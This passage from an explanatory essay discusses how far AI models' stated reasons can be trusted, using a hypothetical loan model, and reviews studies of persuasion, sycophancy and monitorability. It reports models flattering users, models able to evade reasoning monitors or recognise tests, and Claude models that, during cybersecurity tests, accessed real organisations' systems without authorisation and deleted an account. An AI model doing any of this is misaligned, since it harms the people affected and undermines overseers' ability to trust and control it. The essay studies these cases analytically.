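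Emmons and colleagues also argue that monitorability is what matters for supervising a model. Reasoning is monitorable if someone reading it can detect the behaviour they are looking for, so it could omit many details of the computation and still reveal that a model was cheating on a test. Experiments support the idea that the role of the reasoning depends on the task. Young recounts that Lanham and colleagues shortened and corrupted the reasoning of Claude models in 2023 and found that the effect on the answers varied substantially between tasks.

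The reply is persuasive about steps that a model can't do without writing them out, but it doesn't guarantee that the text contains everything that affected the answer. A loan model might have to write out the courier's repayments over five years to get the total right, while the job gap, which it didn't mention, determined how it judged that total. The model may not need to write anything out to recommend refusal, so the lender has little reason to assume that the written reasoning was necessary for the recommendation.

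Readers can also misjudge reasoning they can see. Li and colleagues had three OpenAI models grade another model's analyses of security flaws in computer code. The graders saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. They gave the right grade in only 42 per cent of cases, whereas grading every analysis "correct" would have been right in 53 per cent. All three accepted one analysis that human reviewers rejected because the flaw it described was impossible.

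In a second study, a monitor reliably identified the answers that a hint had changed. But a rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so the monitor's success did not show that the reasoning had helped it. Li and colleagues conclude that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa. They want researchers to state which text they examined and which parts of their argument they tested rather than assumed.

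### Monitorability in 2026

OpenAI's tests suggest that the reasoning of newer models may be getting harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's model card for GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter outputs probably don't explain the whole decline.

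OpenAI also concluded, largely from tests that instructed the models to try, that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. A model's behaviour can evidently improve while its written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to that behaviour.

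These measurements come from one company and cover what a monitor can detect, not whether the reasoning is faithful. They are consistent with the view of Anthropic's interpretability team that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A lender that has checked how well its model's reasoning matches the results of editing files should repeat the check whenever it changes models.

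### What a stated reason has to earn

A related problem arises when researchers use language models to predict what people will choose and explain why. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wenshuo Wang (2026) distinguishes between predicting a choice, producing a plausible rationale for it, and identifying what actually shaped it. Under Wang's proposed standard, only the last counts as explaining the decision, and Wang argues that most current evidence supports only the first two.

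Researchers would have to meet four requirements to claim the last. Wang illustrates the requirements with a model that attributes people's choices between gambles to a stronger concern for losses than for gains. The final column of the table shows how they apply to an AI model's account of its own recommendation.

| Requirement | Account of people's gambles | Loan model's account of itself |
|---|---|---|
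| State exactly what the account is about | Sensitivity to losses, as opposed to a general dislike of risk | The job gap's effect on the recommendation |
| Rule out weaker rivals | A model that knows the choice and adds textbook psychology | Another model that knows the recommendation and guesses the reason |
| Use evidence suited to the claim | Describe the same outcomes as gains or as losses and see whether choices change | Remove the gap and count the refusals |
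| Limit the claim to what the tests covered | The people and gambles in the study | This version of the model and similar files |

To the objection that people misreport their motives too, Wang answers that psychologists already treat people's reports as data to check against other evidence.

The requirements carry over well to a model's account of itself, which is in some ways easier to test because the lender can rerun its model on as many edited files as it likes. Such an account also only has to match the model's own computation, whereas a model's explanation of a person's choice can match that computation and still be wrong about the person.

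Mayne and colleagues address the second requirement directly by comparing models' own explanations with those of unrelated models. The models' own did slightly better, which justifies some trust in them on average, but not enough to rely on any one explanation.

The standard needs an addition before the lender can use it to judge how far to trust untested reasons. Editing the courier's file can show that a stated reason was true, but the model might have stated it by luck. Lindsey's criteria for introspection include grounding, which means that the report would have been different if what it describes had been different. The lender could test for something similar by collecting 50 files in which edits show that debts caused the refusal and 50 in which a job gap did. If the model cites debts in 49 of the first group and 5 of the second, its stated reasons are informative. If it cites debts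 in 48 of the second group instead, the lender can learn almost nothing from its stated reasons about which applicants it refused because of their debts.

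## Whether effects on people can be explained without opening the model

The loan officer read only the finished paragraph, not the model's activations or chain of thought. The paragraph could sway her whether or not it gave the actual reasons for the recommendation. An investigator might therefore be able to explain its effect on her by studying how officers respond to different paragraphs, without opening the model.

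### With the recommendation and without it

The effect of an output is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. For an officer reviewing a file, it is the difference between the decision she would make if the screen showed "refuse" and the one she would make if it showed nothing. She makes only one of these decisions, so nobody can observe the effect on a single decision.

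The lender's ordinary records are a poor substitute because the model recommends refusal mainly for applicants with weak finances, many of whom officers would refuse anyway. Comparing files marked "refuse" with the rest would therefore attribute to the model refusals that the applicants' finances had caused.

Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose the lender collects 200 similar files for which the model recommends refusal, and draws lots to choose 100 on which officers will see the recommendation. The draw is unrelated to the applicants' finances or the officers' habits, so on average the two groups should differ only in whether officers saw the recommendation. Officers refuse 70 of the 100 files with the recommendation and 40 of the 100 without it, so the estimated average effect is 30 percentage points. With groups this small, the estimate could easily be off by 10 points in either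 direction by chance. Showing officers a bare score or "approve" on the other 100 files, instead of no recommendation, would measure a different effect.

### The average effect and the single refusal

The courier is complaining about one refusal, but the recommendation could have changed individual decisions in very different ways and still produced an average effect of 30 points. Both columns of numbers in this table fit the lender's results.

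| How the officer would decide | Files, if nobody defies the model | Files, if as many as possible do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse with or without the recommendation | 40 | 10 |
| Refuse only with it | 30 | 60 |
| Refuse only without it | 0 | 30 |
| Approve either way | 30 | 0 |

In each column, 70 files end in refusal with the recommendation and 40 without it. The uncertainty comes from the third row, which covers officers who distrust the model or who think of making an exception only when they see it turn someone down. The recommendation made the difference in 30 of the 70 refusals if there are no such officers, and in 60 if there are as many as the results allow.

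Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. The probability of necessity, PN, is the chance that an event would not have happened without the supposed cause, given that both occurred. If y is a refusal, x is seeing the recommendation and x′ is not seeing it, a randomised experiment shows only that

[P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y | x) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(y | x), 1 − P(y | x′)] / P(y | x)

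The lower limit is 0.30/0.70, or 43 per cent, and the upper limit is 0.60/0.70, or 86 per cent. A larger experiment would measure the two refusal rates more precisely but would not close the gap between the limits. If the lender could show that a recommendation to refuse never prompts an officer to approve, the answer would be exactly 43 per cent.

On this evidence, neither the courier nor the lender can show whether the recommendation probably caused the refusal. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure to something more than doubles the risk of harm, which guarantees a probability above 50 per cent that the exposure caused the harm. The recommendation multiplies the refusal rate by only 1.75, so a court that applied the rule mechanically would reject the courier's complaint, even though the true probability could be as high as 86 per cent.

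More information about the applicants can narrow the range, as *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) showed. Suppose half the applicants have never missed a payment. Officers refuse 60 per cent of them with the recommendation and 10 per cent without it, and refuse 80 and 70 per cent of the other half. The overall rates are still 70 and 40 per cent. But for someone with the courier's clean record, the probability that the recommendation made the difference is now at least 50/60, or 83 per cent. For the other applicants it is between 13 and 38 per cent.

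Records of what people choose for themselves can help too. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 in every 1,000 patients who receive the drug die, compared with 14 in every 1,000 who don't. Outside the trial, half of all patients choose the drug. Of these, 2 in 1,000 die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who avoid it. Together, the two sets of figures make it certain that the drug caused the death of any patient who chose it and died, whereas the trial alone might suggest a chance of 12.5 per cent. The trial shows that 14 in every 1,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug. Patients who avoid the drug and die already account for all 14, since they are 28 in 1,000 of half the population, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it.

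Real figures will rarely settle a case this clearly. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that partial knowledge of how the causes are connected can also tighten the limits. In the loan office, the most useful knowledge would be about the officer. The lender could have officers enter a provisional decision before the recommendation appears, although this might make them more reluctant to change their minds. If the courier's officer had entered "approve" and switched a minute later, the courier would have much better evidence than any average could give him, without anyone having to examine the model.

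### What makes a model persuasive

Researchers have run large experiments of this type on political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults converse with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive model in ordinary use, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points. In a follow-up with an earlier version of GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

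The researchers also varied the models, their training and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive.

| Change | Average gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.3 |
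| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to each person made little difference in the experiment, although many people fear that AI will persuade this way. The models were more persuasive when they made more claims that someone could check. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between the experiment's conditions.

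The most persuasive settings also tended to make the models less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81 per cent of claims were accurate. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling one model to make things up led it to make more false claims without making it more persuasive. Inaccuracy may be a by-product of making many claims.

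A second set of experiments compared models with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In a separate test, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

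One part of this work bears on whether anyone needs to open the model. The debaters typically took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models' advantage over debaters who had trained against them fell from 4.1 points to zero. Across all the conversations, whether the persuader was a person or a machine no longer made a clear difference once the researchers accounted for the number of claims.

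This is good evidence that the text and its timing can account for most of a model's persuasive advantage, whatever computation produced them. It is weaker evidence about the claims, because the restriction also made the messages shorter and slower. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether each claim adds a little, whether a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or whether people take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. An experimenter could find out more by varying the claims while keeping length and speed the same, without examining any activations.

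Whether participants felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

None of these figures applies directly to the loan officer. The participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes in conversation in the later study, and nothing depended on their opinion of a policy. The officer read one paragraph and had to answer for her decision. In the 2025 experiments, some people only read a 200-word message, and conversations with the same models were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than the message.

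### Looking for harm in real conversations

Experiments show how models can affect people under set conditions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use by having Claude models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the model's or lead them to act against their own values.

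Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which the model might severely distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any type made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

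The model seldom invented the false belief. More often it confirmed something the user already suspected, for example that relatives or government agencies were spying on them. Researchers call such excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief and often to have acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In another 0.018 per cent, users had typically sent a message the model wrote and then regretted it. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret something often don't return to tell the chatbot.

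These figures do not measure effects in the sense defined above, because they include no comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Someone who thanks Claude for confirming a conspiracy might have believed in it just as firmly after reading a web forum instead. The classification is also approximate. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a person might have rated some of the "severe" cases as moderate. Sharma and McCain also work for Anthropic.

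Randomised experiments can provide the missing comparison. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with one of two versions of a chatbot. The sycophantic version was set up to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other was not. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality.

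Cheng and colleagues looked at the text for a possible reason. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, so users may have thought less about that person's point of view. They present this as exploratory, and it would need its own experiment. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found a similar effect on beliefs. Users became more confident without getting any closer to the truth when a system chose information to fit what they already thought.

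Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave the potentially harmful conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual. A company that trains its model on such ratings could therefore make the model more harmful while its users appear more satisfied.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI had already encountered this problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version praised users extravagantly, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

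OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to training. The total score that its training rewards combines several ratings. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to the total, which OpenAI believes weakened the main rating that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI gives no figures, but invented ones show how this could happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main rating and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main rating counts for 90 per cent of the total, the frank reply wins:

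0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76, against 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63

If the two ratings count equally, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.60.

This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. OpenAI called it an early assessment and thought that changes to the model's memory and training data may have contributed. OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the thumbs data to see whether the flattery disappeared. The hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker claimed to have extracted them before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could explain the behaviour.

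Later research found sycophancy in models that had not yet been trained on people's preferences, the step usually blamed for it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These results suggest that GPT-4o was probably somewhat sycophantic long before April. They don't show what made it suddenly worse, because none of the three models was trained on OpenAI's mix of ratings.

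A mechanistic explanation would show what changed inside GPT-4o. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy in models whose weights anyone can download. They found patterns for particular behaviours and added them to the models' activations, much as Lindsey injected patterns for words. One pattern made models agree with false statements, such as a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5, even though they could otherwise answer correctly. Another made them praise the user. Strengthening either pattern had little effect on the other behaviour or on agreement with true statements. If GPT-4o works in a similar way, a repair that stopped the compliments might leave it just as likely to endorse a bad plan.

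Changing a behaviour with a pattern doesn't prove that the model normally produces the behaviour that way. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy using general patterns for roles such as a sceptic or a judge. These worked 68 per cent as well as a purpose-made pattern in one model and 98 per cent as well in another. A pattern can also detect sycophancy but be poor at changing it, as in a study described in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). So the research shows what a mechanism for flattery could look like, but not which mechanism the April update strengthened.

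The reasons ChatGPT gave its users explain even less. Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* describes its reply to a user who had chosen to save a toaster at the expense of several animals in a version of the trolley problem. ChatGPT defended the choice as a reflection of what the user valued. This is a weak justification because it would support any choice. It is also an incomplete explanation of why ChatGPT took the user's side, because it leaves out the training that had made agreement more likely. OpenAI couldn't justify the behaviour by its own standards either, since its published rules for its models include not being sycophantic.

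Evidence about the effect on users consists mostly of individual reports. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* mentions replies that egged on people who appeared to be having psychotic episodes, and one that encouraged someone to emotionally abuse their partner. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* likewise says the updated model endorsed harmful and delusional statements. These reports describe what the model wrote, but give little evidence of what readers then did or whether they would have done it anyway.

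Before the release, OpenAI came close to measuring the effect. It gave the new version to a small group of users and compared them with others, which is the right design. But it recorded ratings, preferences and usage, all of which can improve when a model flatters people. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and the company overruled them because the users seemed happy. If it had also asked people about a decision they were facing, before and after they used the model, it might have found what Cheng and colleagues later found with their own chatbot. Petrocchi and colleagues adopt the indifference view, on which selecting replies because they please people would be manipulative even if such a test had found no effect.

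### When the inside of the model matters

OpenAI could stop the flattery without knowing its cause, because it could go back to the earlier version. The lender could reduce the influence of its model's paragraphs by hiding them until officers have made up their own minds. Both fixes require knowing only that an output has an effect.

Experiments from outside can also trace an effect back through the model to the applicant's file. In the reruns of the courier's file, the model recommended refusal 90 times in 100 with the job gap and 20 times without it. Suppose officers refuse 70 per cent of such files when they see "refuse" and 25 per cent when they see "approve". If the lender removes the gap only from the copy that the model reads, the gap's effect on officers' decisions by way of the recommendation is

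(0.90 − 0.20) × (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.315

The gap would lead to about 31 more refusals per 100 such files. This calculation assumes that officers respond only to the verdict, not to the paragraph's wording. The lender could check this by showing officers differently worded paragraphs with the same verdict.

One of this approach's two main weaknesses is that it requires exposing people to the output. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose low-stakes conflicts, and no ethics committee should let researchers assign people in a mental health crisis to a chatbot that might confirm their delusions. Researchers can test the model on invented users instead, but then they have to assume that it would treat real users the same way.

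A model may behave differently in an experiment than in ordinary use if it can recognise a test, as descriptions of Claude's activations suggested it sometimes could. If a model flattered people less when it detected signs of an experiment, it would seem safer than it is. Random assignment would not correct for this, because everyone assigned to the model would see only how it behaves when tested. Looking inside the model might reveal that it had detected those signs.

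The other weakness is that an experimenter can vary only what she thinks to vary. If the model wrote more forcefully to officers it classified as inexperienced, an experiment that averaged over all officers could miss this. Once someone suspected that perceived experience mattered, the lender could test for it by changing what the model reads about each officer. Descriptions of activations can prompt such a suspicion, as they did for researchers when Claude answered English questions in Russian. But an engineer who found a pattern for "inexperienced officer" in the loan model would still need an experiment on officers to learn whether the more forceful paragraphs changed any decisions.

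## Which explanation serves which audience

The engineer must decide what to repair in the loan model, the officer whether to follow its recommendation, and the courier whether to challenge the refusal. An explanation that helps with one of these decisions may be useless for another. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, matches explanations to people by what each needs to know to do their job.

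### Zednik's what, why and how

Zednik begins with the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, by which a system is opaque to a person who doesn't know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Which elements matter depends on the person. A clerk who enters dates of birth needs to know which format the system accepts, while an engineer who maintains the system needs to know which internal variables the date affects.

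The list of people comes from Tomsett and colleagues, who illustrate it with a system that assesses loan applicants. Operators enter data and receive the result, and executors use the result to make a decision. Decision subjects are the applicants, and data subjects are the earlier borrowers whose records trained the system. Creators build and maintain the system, and examiners check that it is safe and lawful.

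Zednik gives each role a question from David Marr's levels of analysis. Operators ask what the system does, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. Creators ask how it does this. The others mostly ask why, which Zednik takes to mean which facts about the world the output depends on. An executor has to know that a score of 0.794 means a fairly high risk, and an examiner has to know whether the system treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk. Neither needs to know how the network stores a birthplace, so Zednik thinks people who ask why should study the system's environment rather than its internals.

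A well-known story, which Zednik thinks is probably apocryphal, shows how this can work. A neural network learned to tell photographs of enemy tanks from those of friendly ones. All the friendly tanks appeared in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. A map of the most influential pixels would highlight the sky, which would be enough for a commander to decide not to rely on the network. The method fails if the highlighted pixels don't form anything a person can recognise.

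Zednik is right that many people don't need an explanation of a model's internals. But an answer to Zednik's why-question covers only the causes of an output, not whether those causes should have counted or how the output influences its readers. The list of roles also omits members of the public who never apply for a loan but vote on how lenders may use AI. The table adds them and ordinary chatbot users, and applies all three kinds of explanation.

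| Audience | What they must decide | What they most need | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | What to change in the model or its instructions | A mechanistic explanation, checked by editing inputs | A label that fits only the cases they examined |
| Auditors | Whether the system treats people acceptably | Operative reasons across many cases, and a justification for each | Cases that the lender selected |
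| Professional users | Whether to follow a recommendation | A justification that includes the exceptions, and the operative reasons | A convincing argument for a mistaken recommendation |
| Ordinary users | Whether to believe an answer or act on it | Reasons they can check elsewhere, and warning of any attempt to sway them | Fluency, confidence and flattery |
| Decision subjects | Whether to challenge a decision, reapply or go elsewhere | The operative reasons and the rules that applied | A sound reason that made no difference |
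| The public | Whether to allow a use of AI, and on what conditions | An influence explanation covering everyone affected | One striking case, or an average that hides who suffered |

Developers have the clearest need for internal evidence. Zednik points out that a map of influential pixels may show an engineer that a system could safely ignore the edges of an image, but that she will normally need other methods to learn how to make it do so. Similarly, editing the courier's file shows that the loan model gives too much weight to job gaps, but it doesn't show the developer whether to change the model's training or the lender's instructions.

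An auditor has to judge thousands of a lender's decisions, so a true explanation of one refusal is of little use to her. She should choose the applicants' files herself, because the lender could show her only applicants whose debts really did decide the outcome. Editing those files and rerunning the model will usually show which facts affected the decisions. She has more reason to look inside the model if it might detect that her files are a test and treat them differently.

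Professional users usually know a good deal about the case already, so an accurate explanation may tell them nothing new. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a map that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. If the radiologist has already found the lesion, the map doesn't help her diagnose it or decide what to do next. Similarly, the loan officer could already see that 44 is more than 40, and needed to know what the paragraph left out.

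Someone who asks a chatbot whether to combine several debts into one loan is both operator and executor, with no colleague or policy to check the answer against. They can compare the interest rates and fees in the answer with the lender's documents. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that an explanation need not be faithful if the user only wants to know whether to rely on an output. But this user does need to know whether the company behind the chatbot earns a commission on the loan it recommends, because if it does, they might look for options the chatbot left out.

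Zednik thinks decision subjects are entitled to know which factors affected a decision but not how the system represented them, because applicants own their personal data while the provider owns the system. Ownership may be a reason not to publish the model, but the lender could still let an auditor inspect it on the courier's behalf. Knowing the factors doesn't always help. Moshkovitz and colleagues call an explanation practically useless if it tells people to change something they can't, such as their age. Such an explanation could still support a complaint of discrimination.

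The public can't decide from the courier's case alone whether lenders should use such models. Voters would need to know how many refusals the recommendations cause, which applicants are refused as a result, and how many of them would have repaid. The lender should also compare these figures with the figures for officers working without the model, who have their own prejudices.

### What explanation research measures

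Researchers who develop explanation methods seldom test them on any of these audiences. Moshkovitz and colleagues studied 617 papers on explaining machine learning from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. They found that 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11 per cent included a study with users. By contrast, 56 per cent claimed to have tested faithfulness.

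The small percentages are uncertain. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them. An error rate of 12 per cent could greatly distort a figure of 11 per cent, but it could not explain the gap between 11 and 77 per cent. The researchers also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so their results describe machine-learning research rather than all research on explanation.

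In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 15 had difficulty explaining the results to their intended users. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it because the explanations looked as they expected, and only four had run a user study. Eighteen had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, while ten cited rigorous research behind it.

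Even so, 26 of the 34 said that the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to take part, and note that earlier research found practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. A developer who finds a real fault with the help of a doubtful explanation has still benefited, because she can confirm the fault in other ways, but an officer who follows such an explanation may never learn that it was wrong.

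Moshkovitz and colleagues want the field to put definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods. One objection is that deep learning progressed by trial and error long before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that deep learning's developers could see whether predictions were improving, while researchers on explanation have no comparable measure. They criticize methods that claim to help people, not research that studies models for its own sake.

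They propose testing automatic measures against how well people perform a particular task. For example, before the lender used faithfulness scores to choose an explanation tool for its officers, it would check that officers using higher-scoring tools caught more mistaken recommendations.

### Better decisions or more agreement

An explanation can make people more likely to follow a system's advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. The effect on their decisions then depends on how often the system is right. The share of correct decisions is

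C = pa + (1 − p)b

where p is the share of recommendations that are correct, a is how often officers follow a correct one and b is how often they overrule a mistaken one. The table gives invented figures for a group of loan officers.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officers follow a correct recommendation (a) | 75% | 90% |
| Officers overrule a mistaken recommendation (b) | 50% | 10% |
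| Correct decisions if the model is right 80% of the time | 70% | 74% |
| Correct decisions if the model is right 60% of the time | 65% | 58% |

With the better model, the explanations increase the share of correct decisions, even though the officers now miss nine in ten of the model's mistakes instead of half. A trial that reported only that share would make the explanations look successful. With the worse model, the same change in behaviour leads to worse decisions. A trial therefore has to report a and b separately.

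Experiments on real explanations have had mixed results. Danry and colleagues cite research in which honest explanations helped people judge whether information was true, improved their decisions or reduced over-reliance on AI. They also cite studies in which people hardly engaged with individual explanations and relied instead on a general impression of how competent the system was.

Two of the experiments they describe changed how people received the advice. In one, researchers compared three designs that limited access to the AI's recommendations, so that people had to think for themselves about which foods were healthy. These designs reduced over-reliance, but people found them more demanding. In the other, the system turned its explanation into a question. People who saw the questions were better at spotting logically flawed statements than both people who got no feedback and people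 who got explanations from a system that was always correct. The loan officer might do better with "Does this applicant's payment record justify an exception?" than with a paragraph defending the limit.

Danry and colleagues tested what an explanation adds to an AI system's verdict. They had 589 people rate 20 news headlines each on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system judged the headline true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. One randomly assigned group saw only this verdict, while the others also saw a reason for it. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had written the reasons by completing phrases such as "This is false because". All participants received some wrong verdicts, and the explanations shown with these supported the wrong answer.

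| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief from a wrong verdict alone (points) | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change when an explanation defended it (points) | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. Despite the paper's title, this comparison measures how far beliefs moved, not how often, and the researchers had not planned it. People's starting ratings may explain part of the difference, since someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can go up by only one point but down by three. The comparison with a bare verdict is stronger evidence, because people were randomly assigned to see the explanations.

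People's scores on a test of careful thinking made no clear difference to how far the false verdicts misled them. Danry and colleagues also broke each explanation down into its premises and conclusion, and found that people were less convinced when the conclusion didn't follow. This suggests that readers can sometimes spot an invalid argument, but that ability won't protect them from a valid argument with a false premise, or from one that misleads by omission, as the loan model's paragraph did.

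The experiment doesn't show how often deceptive explanations occur in ordinary use. The researchers also selected the most relevant and least repetitive explanations, so GPT-3's unfiltered ones might have been less persuasive. But current models write far better than GPT-3, and their unfiltered explanations could well be more persuasive than the ones in the experiment.

### One set of incidents, several explanations

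In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident and revised the original explanation. The affected organisations, the developers, outside auditors and the public had reason to ask what had happened, but they needed different evidence.

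The organisations needed a record of which systems a model had reached and what it had read, changed or deleted. The two organisations Anthropic had contacted by the July report had not noticed anything. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data and deleted a user's account. The company could not have learned which records to restore from an explanation of the model's beliefs. The record also has to be accurate. Anthropic first wrote in September that one model had broken into several neighbouring systems, then corrected this to one system.

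Developers needed to know what to change. Anthropic said in July that the models had mostly believed their targets were part of the simulation, so the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended). On that view, the main fix was to secure the testing environment. The evidence was the models' chains of thought, which regularly described the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

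Rerunning edited transcripts gave a different result. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 just before it committed to a harmful plan and added signs that its surroundings were real. With those signs, it wrote that its surroundings might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of runs with or without them. When the transcript included an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet, the model never carried out the original plan, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

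Opus 4.7 needed a different fix. It wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference: the model acted against it in 67 per cent of runs instead of 69. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Without evidence from inside the models, the developers could learn from these reruns that Opus 4.7 responded to a lack of permission, while Mythos 5 often carried on despite signs of possible harm.

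An auditor would also want to know whether the models' stated reasons were sincere. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly reached that conclusion after only about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs, so something about the situation had biased how it read them. These results don't show whether it privately doubted what it wrote.

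To investigate this question, the researchers examined 234 actions for which the model had referred to a simulation. They used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. In 44 cases, the descriptions contained signs that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt that they were simulated. Because these descriptions can contain false statements, Anthropic considers this only weak evidence that the model's words did not fully reflect its internal state.

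Researchers could judge the reasons the models gave without settling what the models believed. When asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system, Opus 4.7 said yes in 75 per cent of samples. When researchers asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted, so its justification failed whether or not it had been sincere.

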